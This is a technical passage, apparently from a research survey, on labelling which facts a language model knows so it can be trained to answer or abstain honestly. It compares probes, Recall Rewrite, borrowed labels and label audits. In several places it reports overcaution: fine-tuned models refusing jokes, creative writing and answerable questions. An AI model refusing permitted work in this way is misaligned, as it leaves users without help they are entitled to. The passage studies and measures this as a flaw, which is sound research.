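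GeoDe had the highest score of the three in all eight comparisons, although two of its leads over R-Tuning on Qwen3 were under a point. Most of the benefit seems to come from the filter, since replacing graded labels with the probe's labels didn't reliably help by itself and lowered the TriviaQA score on Qwen3.

### How much to keep

An and colleagues varied the share of questions kept for Qwen3 8B.

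| Share kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

A smaller share gives cleaner labels but less training data, so these results reflect both effects. If An and colleagues chose 25% because it did best in these tests, GeoDe's measured lead is also somewhat inflated.

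A cleaner experiment held the amount of data fixed and trained on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary, the middle quarter or the nearest quarter. The scores on TriviaQA were 77.6, 74.6 and 73.2. This supports the claim that labels are more accurate farther from the boundary, as does the probe's AUROC, which dropped below 0.6 for the tenth of the questions nearest the boundary. But many of the labels in the nearest quarter must have been little better than guesses, and the model trained on them still scored only 1.8 points below R-Tuning. The combined score doesn't seem to depend very strongly on accurate labels, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that a method has found the knowledge boundary.

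### Does the gain need a probe?

Builders can also remove doubtful questions by sampling. For Qwen3 8B, the stricter, ten-response version of R-Tuning achieved nearly half of GeoDe's improvement over ordinary R-Tuning on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It also beat the version of GeoDe that reads the activation after the answer on TriviaQA (76.2 against 75.6) and tied with it on Natural Questions. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute. Sampling ten responses to each of the 77,622 questions would mean generating about 776,000 responses, whereas the first version of GeoDe needs 10,000 and one pass over each remaining question.

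There is an obvious objection to GeoDe, which is that the probe learns from the same noisy labels it is supposed to clean up. This is less of a problem than it sounds if the errors are random. Consider questions with similar activations, and let η be the share that the model knows. Suppose that a known question gets a false "unknown" label with probability a, and an unknown question gets a false "known" label with probability b. The share labelled "known" is

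η(1 − a) + (1 − η)b.

An ideal probe puts its boundary where this equals one half, which is at

η = (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

If a and b are equal and below one half, the boundary is at η = 0.5, where it would be without errors. If a is 0.2 and b is zero, the boundary moves to 0.625, and the probe will label some questions unknown even though the model probably knows the answers. The filter helps here too, because most of those questions lie close to the boundary and GeoDe drops them.

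Grading errors do more damage when they cluster in one kind of question. Seo and colleagues give the example of a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a grader marks other correct answers wrong. If many questions about scientists' fields have this fault, the probe can learn to classify all questions of that kind as unknown to the model. It may even place them far from the boundary, where GeoDe treats labels as most reliable. Hand-grading the model's responses to a sample of the kept questions would reveal this, but grading them against the same faulty reference answers wouldn't.

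Dropping the middle also leaves the model without examples of close decisions. The experiment with quarters suggests this is worth it overall, since training on the farthest questions produced the best model. But the combined score pools easy and hard questions, so it could hide worse decisions on the hard ones. The filter also removes the questions for which the knowledge threshold matters most. A builder who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a correct answer is good would label a question with an accuracy of 0.6 unknown, but GeoDe may leave it out, so the training data wouldn't show the model whether to answer it.

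The combined score can rise even when a method loses more right answers than it avoids wrong ones. In another test, An and colleagues gave the models a retrieved passage that contained the answer. R-Tuning produced 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong answers, while the after-answer version of GeoDe produced 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. GeoDe's combined score was higher, at 69.3 compared with 63.7, but it produced 5.2 fewer right answers and only 2.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than twice as much as giving a right one. When they added a distracting passage, GeoDe produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning.

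### Training on what the activations support

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence, from longer texts, that internal signals can beat an outside check. The researchers had three 7-billion-parameter models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split the texts into single claims and tested two filters for removing doubtful ones. The external filter kept claims that a reference document supported, while the internal filter kept claims that a probe classed as true from the model's activations. A language model then merged the remaining claims into a training text, or wrote a refusal if none were left.

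The internal filter produced the more accurate model in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. In Mistral's biographies, 29.6% of claims were correct before fine-tuning, 69.5% after fine-tuning with the external filter, and 76.6% with the internal one. The internal filter did better even though the reference documents supported fewer of the claims in its training data. Newman and colleagues' explanation, which is in line with Schulman's view, is that training on true but unfamiliar claims encourages the model to make claims it can't support.

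Another possible explanation is that the model learned to write vaguer sentences, which are easier to get right. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only the document check accepted. The researchers kept the number of claims per training text equal, but that doesn't rule this explanation out. As accuracy rose, Mistral's biographies also shrank from about 63 claims to about 11, and its refusal rate rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. The external filter had nearly the same effects, so these drawbacks aren't specific to the probe.

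The method still needs outside evidence, because the researchers trained each probe on claims checked against documents. They used 151 to 250 subjects per dataset and trained a separate probe for each combination of model, dataset and source of text. The Llama-2 probe for human-written biographies failed, rejecting every claim.

An and colleagues credit this work as the source of their baseline without a filter, but the two procedures share little beyond the use of a probe. Newman and colleagues removed claims that the probe classified as false, while the baseline assigns a refusal or an answer to each short question. The baseline's mixed results are therefore not evidence against the original method.

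### When a probe is worth using

A probe makes most sense for a builder with open weights, a large pool of similar questions and too little computing power to sample responses to all of them. The probe should probably be trained on fewer questions than GeoDe uses, with more reliable labels. If 2,560 questions are enough, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for their simpler probe, sampling ten responses to each takes 25,600 responses. That is more than GeoDe's 10,000 but a small fraction of the number needed for the whole pool. Earlier layers are also worth testing, since GeoDe uses the final layer, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues generally got their best results from earlier ones.

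Before using a probe's labels, the builder should test the probe on subjects left out of its training and compare it with a text-only classifier and with the model's token probabilities. If the text-only classifier does as well, the probe may only be sorting questions by subject. The builder doesn't need the probe if token probabilities work just as well.

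## Labelling the claims in long answers

A single label works for a question whose answer is one fact, but not for a request such as "Tell me a bio of Dick Hanley". The response may state thirty facts, of which the model knows twelve. If the builder labels the request known, the model trains on eighteen facts it doesn't know. If the builder labels it unknown, the model learns to withhold the twelve it does know. Moving the knowledge threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

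Labelling sentence by sentence doesn't solve this. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used score for long texts, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Builders therefore split the response into short statements that each contain one piece of information, called claims, and label each one. Newman and colleagues' probes worked on such claims.

### Splitting a response

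A language model usually splits the answer into claims. A second model then checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and the answer's FActScore is the share of claims that the source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this method: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption is false for most biographies, where a person's profession matters more than the month they won an award.

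Splitting an answer into claims also loses context. A claim such as "He has appeared in numerous films" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that combined two men called Dick Hanley, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supported each claim, so the biography scored 100%. Claim-level knowledge labels would miss this error too, since a model can know facts about both men and still confuse them.

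### Recall Rewrite step by step

This kind of score measures whether claims are true, but someone building honesty training data needs to find out whether the target model knows them. Becker and colleagues designed Recall Rewrite to test this. They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written responses, then removed from the responses whatever the base version of Qwen 3 4B didn't know. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model used as the teacher, did everything except answer the test questions.

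1. The teacher lists the facts a student would need in order to write the response, including unstated ones, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Opinions and simple inferences from the prompt stay in without a test.
2. For each remaining claim, the teacher writes five questions that shouldn't give the answer away.
3. The target model answers each question twice at temperature 0.5.
4. The teacher marks each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
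5. The claim is known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
6. The teacher rewrites the response without the unknown claims, changing as little as possible. If too little remains, the target becomes a fixed refusal.

One response in the dataset says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten answers supported the claim, and three contradicted it by naming Lwów, Kraków or Lublin. The three wrong answers came from different questions, so all five questions had a supporting answer and three of them also had a contradicting one. The claim met the first condition and failed the second, and the teacher deleted it.

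This looks like a false-unknown label. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, and the model passed a separate test on whether Warsaw was the capital in 1640. It also passed the test for an almost identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, because the questions for that claim mentioned Kraków and produced no contradictory answers.

The rule's strictness depends on whether the model's wrong answers contradict the claim. Suppose they always do, and the model answers each wording correctly with independent probability p. A question then gets at least one contradicting answer with probability 1 − p². The claim passes 95% of the time at p = 0.9, about half the time at p = 0.7 and 10% of the time at p = 0.5. If wrong answers are too vague to contradict the claim, only the first condition matters, and the claim passes half the time at p = 0.17.

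Under this rule, 79.4% of the 39,853 claims that needed testing counted as known to Qwen 3 4B. The teacher removed the other 8,199 and turned 302 responses into refusals.

### Three rival methods

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids testing claims. For prompts that call for facts, the base model writes its own training responses, on the assumption that it knows what it writes. A pilot with Llama-2 7B supports part of this reasoning. The model's biographies were 55.4% supported when it had retrieved documents and 39.1% supported when it did not. Training it on the biographies written with documents lowered the 39.1% figure to 35.7%, while training it on those written without documents lowered it less, to 37.9%. But training on text written without documents also trains the model on its own mistakes.

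UNIT-cut keeps the human-written response and removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, look at the model's likeliest alternatives to each token x in a claim. A language-inference model sorts these into tokens that keep the meaning, tokens that contradict it, and tokens that change the subject. Then

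CCP(x) = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)),

and the claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of CCP over its tokens. Suppose that after "Warsaw became the capital in", the model gives 0.6 to 1596, 0.2 to other years and 0.2 to words such as "the". The last group drops out, so CCP is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the other tokens are certain, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25.

Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unknown. Like R-Tuning-U, this fixes the split between known and unknown in advance. Multiplying token probabilities also tends to make longer claims look less certain.

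Evidence Rewrite, also from Becker and colleagues, adds a check to FLAME's approach. The base model writes a long response, GPT-4o-mini removes the claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, and the rest becomes the training target. A claim counts as known if the model states it correctly once, so some lucky guesses are labelled as knowledge.

### Results for biographies

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported counts below are calculated from their other figures. The last column shows the average share of supported claims per biography, with a refusal counted as 100%.

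| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Score with refusals at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

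Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%. It also halved the number of supported claims, because the model refused to write about half the people.

The final column makes the method look much better than it is, because a model that refused every request would score 100. Without the refusals, Recall Rewrite's average falls from 76.4 to about 52. That comparison is still uneven, because the model trained on the original responses also wrote about the people Recall Rewrite skipped. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the share of supported claims was about 48% with the original responses and 56% with Recall Rewrite. So roughly 8 points of the 20-point gain in the table come from better biographies and 12 from skipping harder subjects.

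Most of these refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true. For example, the other model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, a broader set of 500 subjects. Recall Rewrite refused 55 of them, including eight for which at least 70% of the other model's claims were correct. One of the eight was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. All 21 of the other model's claims about it were correct.

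*FactReasoner* (2025) uses F₁@K, which combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, defined as min(S/K, 1). S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected in a full answer. A refusal scores zero because S = 0, even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

A fairer comparison uses c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. Recall Rewrite produced about 2,500 fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut and about 4,100 fewer unsupported ones, so it is better if c is above roughly 0.6, and UNIT-cut is better below that. UNIT-cut also beats the original data at any c, because it removed a third of the unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones. Evidence Rewrite isn't the best option at any value of c. These comparisons weight all claims equally, as the underlying scores do.

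FLAME's poor result conflicts with the result Lin and colleagues reported, in which the supervised stage raised Llama-2 70B's biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. The most likely reason is model size, because a 4-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes in its own text and FLAME trains the model on all of them.

### Varying the share of known claims

The methods differ in many ways besides their labels, so Becker and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They built three datasets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied how many of the tested claims in the answers were known.

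| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that the labels matter, since fine-tuning on known claims produced a different model from fine-tuning on unknown ones. But nearly all of the gain comes in the step from 50% to 100%. WildHalu shows the same pattern, with 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0% supported. No dataset fell between 50% and 100% known, so the experiment can't show whether 90% would perform more like 100% or 50%. Builders need to know this because no labelling method removes every unknown claim.

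Refusals rose in the same step, from 13 to 214, although all three datasets contained the same number of refusal examples. Perhaps a model learns to refuse only if the answers it trains on don't also teach it to state things it doesn't know. Part of the gain in accuracy again comes from skipping hard subjects. The number of claims per answer also varied, because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from.

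Another test separates the effect of the claim labels from that of the refusals more cleanly. With only 100 refusals in the training data, the model trained under the standard rule refused to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly below UNIT-cut. A stricter rule, which required both answers to support the claim on at least three questions, kept 53.6% of the tested claims instead of 79.4%. The model trained under this rule refused 65 biographies, but 49.8% of its claims were supported. Stricter claim labels therefore seem to improve the biographies themselves. The comparison also suggests that much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut comes from its refusal examples.

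### Cost and the teacher model

The teacher cost $43.98 for the whole dataset, or about 1.3 cents per response, mostly for writing questions. At the same rate, a million responses would cost about $12,700. The target model also has to produce nearly 400,000 short answers for the 3,468 prompts. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large datasets and see it more as a precise diagnostic tool.

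The teacher's mistakes become errors in the labels. About 19% of the deleted claims had no contradicting answer. In one case, the target model described "language models" and the teacher did not count that as support for a claim about *large* language models. The teacher also refused too often when rewriting. In seven of the 302 refusals, it had removed no claims, and some refusals were responses to requests for jokes or drawings. The trained model learned to do the same and refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. A builder can prevent much of this by allowing a refusal only when the prompt calls for facts and the teacher has removed at least one claim.

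A different teacher might also change the ranking of the methods. Recall Rewrite used GPT-5-mini and Evidence Rewrite used the older GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gap between them may come from the teachers.

### Deleting, hedging or abstaining

Once a claim has an "unknown" label, the builder can delete the claim, attach a warning to it, or replace the whole response with a refusal.

Deletion works best for details. One response defined dark matter and added that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The target model gave 27% all ten times. That figure is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Deleting the percentage left a correct definition that the model could support. Deletion can also damage a text. After the teacher removed every mention of a song called "What Is Love", the response still included an offer to tell the user more about "the song".

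Hedging keeps uncertain details in the answer. UNIT-ref, a second method from Wu and colleagues, leaves the response unchanged and adds a list of uncertain claims after it. The model would learn to write "85%" with a warning when its own answer is 27%, as with R-Tuning's "I am unsure". *LoGU* (2024) avoids this by starting from the model's own response, checking its claims against outside evidence and rewriting selected ones to express doubt. But like Evidence Rewrite, it judges each claim from one response. A builder who chooses hedging should also check for overuse. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for hedging in long answers, separately measures how often a model gets known facts right and how often it expresses uncertainty about unknown ones.

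Abstaining is right when the unknown claim is what the user asked for. One prompt quoted a lyric from "Dear Prudence" and asked for the song and its author. The target model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times. Removing the title and author left nothing useful, so the teacher correctly wrote a refusal. If the user had asked for a history of the Beatles, the same unknown claim would have been a detail the teacher should delete.

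## Labels taken from another model or from people

In Recall Rewrite, a stronger model writes the questions and marks the answers, but the target model still has to take the test. A builder can skip the test altogether by borrowing the labels:

- reuse a published "I don't know" dataset that somebody built for a different model;
- copy a stronger model's replies, so that the target model learns to answer where the stronger model answered and abstain where it abstained;
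- label with a smaller or older model, because it is cheaper to run or because its labels already exist;
- ask people which questions are answerable.

A label made with another model describes what that model knows. It is right for the target model only if both models know the answer or neither does.

### Counting the mismatches

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Masked by Consensus*. On average, two of them agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Suppose the labelling model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, the target model knows 500, and they agree on 800. Labels based on what the labelling model knows would then mark 150 questions as known that the target doesn't know, and 50 as unknown that it does know.

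| | Target model knows (500) | Target model doesn't know (500) |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelling model knows**, so the label is "known" (600) | 450 correct labels | 150 taught to guess |
| **Labelling model doesn't know**, so the label is "unknown" (400) | 50 taught to withhold | 350 correct labels |

A quarter of the "known" labels and an eighth of the "unknown" labels are false. A builder who copies labels from a stronger model should expect this pattern, in which the target model learns to guess more often than it learns to withhold answers it knows. If the weaker model labels the questions for the stronger one, the error counts are reversed, and training teaches the stronger model to guess on 50 questions and withhold answers it knows on 150.

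In general, if the labelling model knows a share a of the questions, the target model knows a share b, and they disagree on a share d, then

taught to guess = (d + a − b)/2,
taught to withhold = (d − a + b)/2.

Two models with the same accuracy can know different things, so equal benchmark scores don't make one model's labels safe to use for another. For example, with d = 0.2 and a = b, the labels contain 100 errors of each kind per 1,000 questions.

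The 80% figure comes from one answer per question, so some of the disagreement is probably due to lucky guesses and grading errors. The real mismatch may be smaller than in the table.

### What happens when the labels are swapped

Cheng and colleagues tested this by repeating their supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-chat with labels made for two other chat models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The table gives shares of the TriviaQA test questions, with "known" and "unknown" defined by Llama's own labels.

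| Source of the training labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 61.9% |

The model lost more than a third of its correct answers with Mistral's labels and more than two-thirds with Baichuan's. The accuracy of the answers it still gave was about the same (83% with its own labels, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's). Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs its own labels.

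However, the borrowed datasets marked different questions as unknown and also contained many "unknown" labels, which would make any model refuse more often. A rough calculation can separate the effects of these two changes. Suppose the model's readiness to decline follows one bell curve for known questions and another for unknown ones. The distance between the centres of the curves then measures how well the model tells the two groups apart, however often it refuses. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply a distance of about 1.18 standard deviations with Llama's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's.

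On this estimate, Llama learned almost the same distinction between known and unknown questions from Mistral's labels as from its own, and most of the harm came from the extra refusals. With Baichuan's labels, it also learned a worse distinction. A better-controlled test would lower the threshold for the borrowed labels until they marked as many questions "unknown" as Llama's own labels did. The experiment also gives no evidence about whether borrowed labels train a model to guess, since wrong answers fell with both sets.

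No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to swap knowledge labels in this way. The nearest studies examine one model imitating another. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looks at questions that smaller "student" models got right by majority vote before training on a teacher model's outputs, but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students had often picked up the teacher's overconfidence and made up answers. This shows that imitation can teach a model to guess, but not how often it does. The paper also traces the overconfidence to the teacher's own reinforcement learning, so the students may have copied that overconfidence rather than facts they lacked.

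Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on replies from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Some of the training questions could not be answered from the information given. When they added more DeepSeek replies from another dataset, the trained model declined 78.4% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 51.9%. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 55.4% to 47.1%, and it declined 24.1% of them, up from 17.3%. Copying more replies clearly made the model worse on answerable questions, although the change of dataset may account for some of the drop.

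*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on honesty datasets. Claude wrote the original responses, but responses regenerated by Qwen models generally worked better, which supports using a model's own words in the training targets. However, an ordinary chat dataset also produced high honesty scores, so the benefit may have little to do with what the model knows.

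### Why one model can predict another's mistakes

Other experiments also seem to support taking labels from another model. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether an answer was correct. A predictor built from Mistral 7B was better at ranking Llama-2 7B's right answers above its wrong ones than one built from Llama-2 7B itself.

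*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were both trained to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would get an exam question right. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. However, Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so predicting "right" every time would do as well, which weakens the evidence that a model has no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

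Their other results are more convincing. They used graded answers from eight models to train a predictor based on Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC on Qwen3-8B's answers was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. On answers from Phi-3-mini, a model left out of its training data, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

These predictors can use both the difficulty of the question and their own knowledge of whether the answer looks right. A predictor that has learned that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut can mark another model's answer of "Hartford" correct without any information about that model. To separate these two sources of information, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels, so only the question could help predict the labels.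 A predictor trained on this data did moderately well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers.

Models probably find the same questions difficult because they learn from overlapping text, which repeats some facts often and others rarely. If two models each got 60% of questions right independently, they would agree on 52%, well below the 80% that Ashuach and colleagues observed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Labels from a close relative of the target model should therefore fit the target better than labels from an unrelated model, but the 2025 study didn't train any models on such labels.

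Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, probes trained on the model's own activations did little or no better. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, they did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. They had no such advantage in maths.

Choosing those questions handicaps the outside probe, because anything it has learned about the other model's success now favors the wrong prediction. But this handicap could arise only if the activations carry information specific to each model. Both kinds of probe were also much less accurate on these questions. In the table of 1,000, these questions correspond to the 200 mismatches, where every borrowed label is wrong.

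A builder can borrow a predictor, but still has to give it the target model's own responses. Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues trained their predictors on graded answers, and the best predictors also saw the answer they were judging, so these results don't show that one model's successes and failures can be used in place of another's. Borrowing a predictor is useful when reference answers are scarce, since Kapoor and colleagues found 1,000 graded answers almost as useful as 20,000.

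The cut-off needs checking on new kinds of question. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on exam questions and tested it on TriviaQA, where it ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895). However, its confidence differed from actual accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the one trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the gap to 3.1 points.

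### Questions nobody can answer

Some questions, such as "Are we alone in the universe?", have no known answer, so people can label them unanswerable for any model without testing it. To build the SelfAware dataset, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each candidate independently. SelfAware keeps only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

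In a sample of 100 of these questions, 25 had no scientific consensus, 15 required imagining the future, 27 depended on personal preference, 10 had too many variables, and 23 were philosophical. "I don't know" isn't the best reply to all of them. In one question, John made 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and the model must work out how long the money would last if he spent 3 or 5 dollars a week. A good reply would be that it would last eight weeks at 3 dollars or nearly five weeks at 5 dollars. For the question about life elsewhere, a better target than "I don't know" would explain that nobody knows.

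Human labels are less reliable here than the unanimous vote makes them seem. Two volunteers judged 100 questions sampled from the full dataset and averaged 84.9% on F1, a score that drops when they miss unanswerable questions or mark answerable ones as unanswerable.

SelfAware also contains 2,337 "answerable" questions from three public datasets. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models should be able to answer them because the information is on Wikipedia. GPT-4 got only 42.6% of them right, though in a small sample, and text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, got 10.6%. The matching rule may have marked some correct answers wrong, but a builder who treated "answerable" as "known" would still have trained the older model to guess on most of these questions. Gottesman and Geva's results for Wikipedia page views suggest that a subject's fame is a weak guide to what a model knows, though people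 trying to predict this would probably rely on it.

A model can also be good at declining questions that no model could answer but poor at declining ordinary questions whose answers it doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on 8,857 questions about invented entities. With only an instruction to admit ignorance, it declined 92% of these but just 54% of the TriviaQA questions labelled unknown. After supervised fine-tuning, it declined 98% and 84% respectively.

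A model can also decline some kinds of unanswerable questions far more often than others. The model that Liang and colleagues started from declined 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but only 9.4% of those in their own test, which included questions with missing information or false premises. Human-labelled unanswerable questions belong in the training data, but the builder should score them separately from questions that have an answer the target model doesn't know.

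### When to borrow, and how to check

Human labels are suitable for questions nobody can answer, and builders can reuse them for different models as long as the questions remain unanswered. For questions with known answers, it is better to take the questions and reference answers from a published dataset and make new labels by asking the target model. The builder needs access to that model to train it anyway, and asking it each question once takes about as much compute as asking another model of the same size.

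Labels from other models are more useful for a first sort of a very large collection of questions. If several models from different developers all fail a question, a target model of similar ability will probably fail it too. If they all succeed, that is weaker evidence about a target model much less capable than they are. A builder who copies a stronger model's replies should check the abstentions as well as the answers.

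Before using borrowed labels, the builder can check them with 3,000 responses from the target model:

1. Draw 150 questions at random from those with a borrowed "known" label and 150 from those with a borrowed "unknown" label.
2. Ask the target model each question ten times, under the conditions users will have. Set the first response aside and make a new label from the other nine.
3. Count the two kinds of error separately. If 30 of the "known" labels are false, the error rate is 20%, give or take about 6 points. If 15 of the "unknown" labels are false, it is 10%, give or take about 5.
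4. Weight the rates by the make-up of the dataset. If 60% of its labels are "known", the overall error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%.
5. Now label each question from the first response alone and compare these labels with those from the other nine, using the same weights. If fewer than 16% are wrong, asking the target model once gives better labels than borrowing.

The builder should also break the errors down by subject. Borrowed labels may be accurate enough for questions about world capitals but not for questions about record companies. In that case, only the questions about record companies need new labels.

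## Measuring and reducing errors in the finished labels

Labels made from the target model's own answers can be wrong too, because of lucky guesses and grading errors. A single overall error rate isn't enough to judge them, since labeling an unknown fact as known does a different kind of harm from labeling a known fact as unknown.

Suppose the target model knows the answers to 6,000 of 10,000 questions, and the labelling process mislabels 10% of the known questions and 15% of the unknown ones.

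| | Truly known (6,000) | Truly unknown (4,000) | Wrong share of these targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** as target | 5,400 | 600 | 10% |
| **"I don't know"** as target | 600 | 3,400 | 15% |

The shares in the last column depend on how hard the dataset is, even if the labelling process stays the same. Let s be the share of questions the model knows, α the error rate on known questions and β the error rate on unknown ones. Then

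wrong share of "I don't know" targets = sα / (sα + (1 − s)(1 − β)),
wrong share of answer targets = (1 − s)β / ((1 − s)β + s(1 − α)).

On a harder dataset, where the model knows only 2,000 of the 10,000 questions, 40% of the answer targets are wrong but only 3% of the "I don't know" targets are. On an easy dataset, where it knows 9,000, 2% of the answer targets and 51% of the "I don't know" targets are wrong. The overall error rate hardly shows this difference, since it is 14% on the harder dataset and 10.5% on the easy one.

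Two error rates don't fully describe the errors in knowledge labels, because questions near the knowledge threshold get the wrong label far more often than the rest. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which deals with image labels, distinguishes errors like these, whose rate depends on both the class and the individual item, from errors whose rate depends only on the class.

### An audit before training

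1. Draw 300 questions at random from those labelled known and 300 from those labelled unknown.
2. Put each one to the target model again, with new random seeds and with several prompts like those users will write. Four prompts with five responses each would do. Apply the original definition of knowing to get a second label.
3. Have two people read every question whose label changed and a random quarter of those whose label didn't. They need the responses, the reference answer and a search engine.
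4. Record the cause of each error they find.
5. Estimate the wrong share separately for the two labels.

Asking the model again isn't enough to measure label errors. If a one-response label is wrong 10% of the time and the audit only repeats the process, the two labels will differ on 18% of the questions (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which overstates the error rate. Basing the second label on twenty responses makes it more reliable. But if the reference list lacks an alias for the correct answer, both labels will be wrong in the same way, and only a person who reads the unchanged labels will notice the error.

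| Cause | Usual error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grader failed a right answer | False-unknown | Fix the grader or alias list and regrade the saved responses |
| Grader passed a wrong answer | False-known | Fix the grader and regrade |
| Reference answer is wrong or outdated | Either | Correct it and regrade |
| Question has several right answers | False-unknown | Rewrite it, or accept them all |
| Model guessed right | False-known | Take more responses |
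| Answer changes with the prompt | Either | Label under the product's own prompt |

Suppose 36 of the 300 "unknown" labels change, and the readers confirm that 33 of them were wrong. They also read 66 of the 264 unchanged labels and find three wrong, which scales up to an estimated 12 among all 264. The estimated error rate is (33 + 12)/300 = 15%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

If the same exercise gives 10% for the "known" labels, the builder can calculate α and β. With 4,000 "unknown" labels and 6,000 "known" ones, there are about 600 errors of each kind. That makes about 5,400 + 600 = 6,000 truly known questions and 4,000 truly unknown ones, so α is about 10% and β about 15%. Those are the rates to use when predicting how the process will do on a harder or easier dataset.

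### Errors that cluster

AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 question sets with a label on each question for whether a model should answer or abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, audited it by running four of their own models on 35,641 questions. They flagged a question if all four models made the same decision and the published label said the opposite. The flagged share of each set was

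CW = (questions where all four contradict the label) / (questions in the set).

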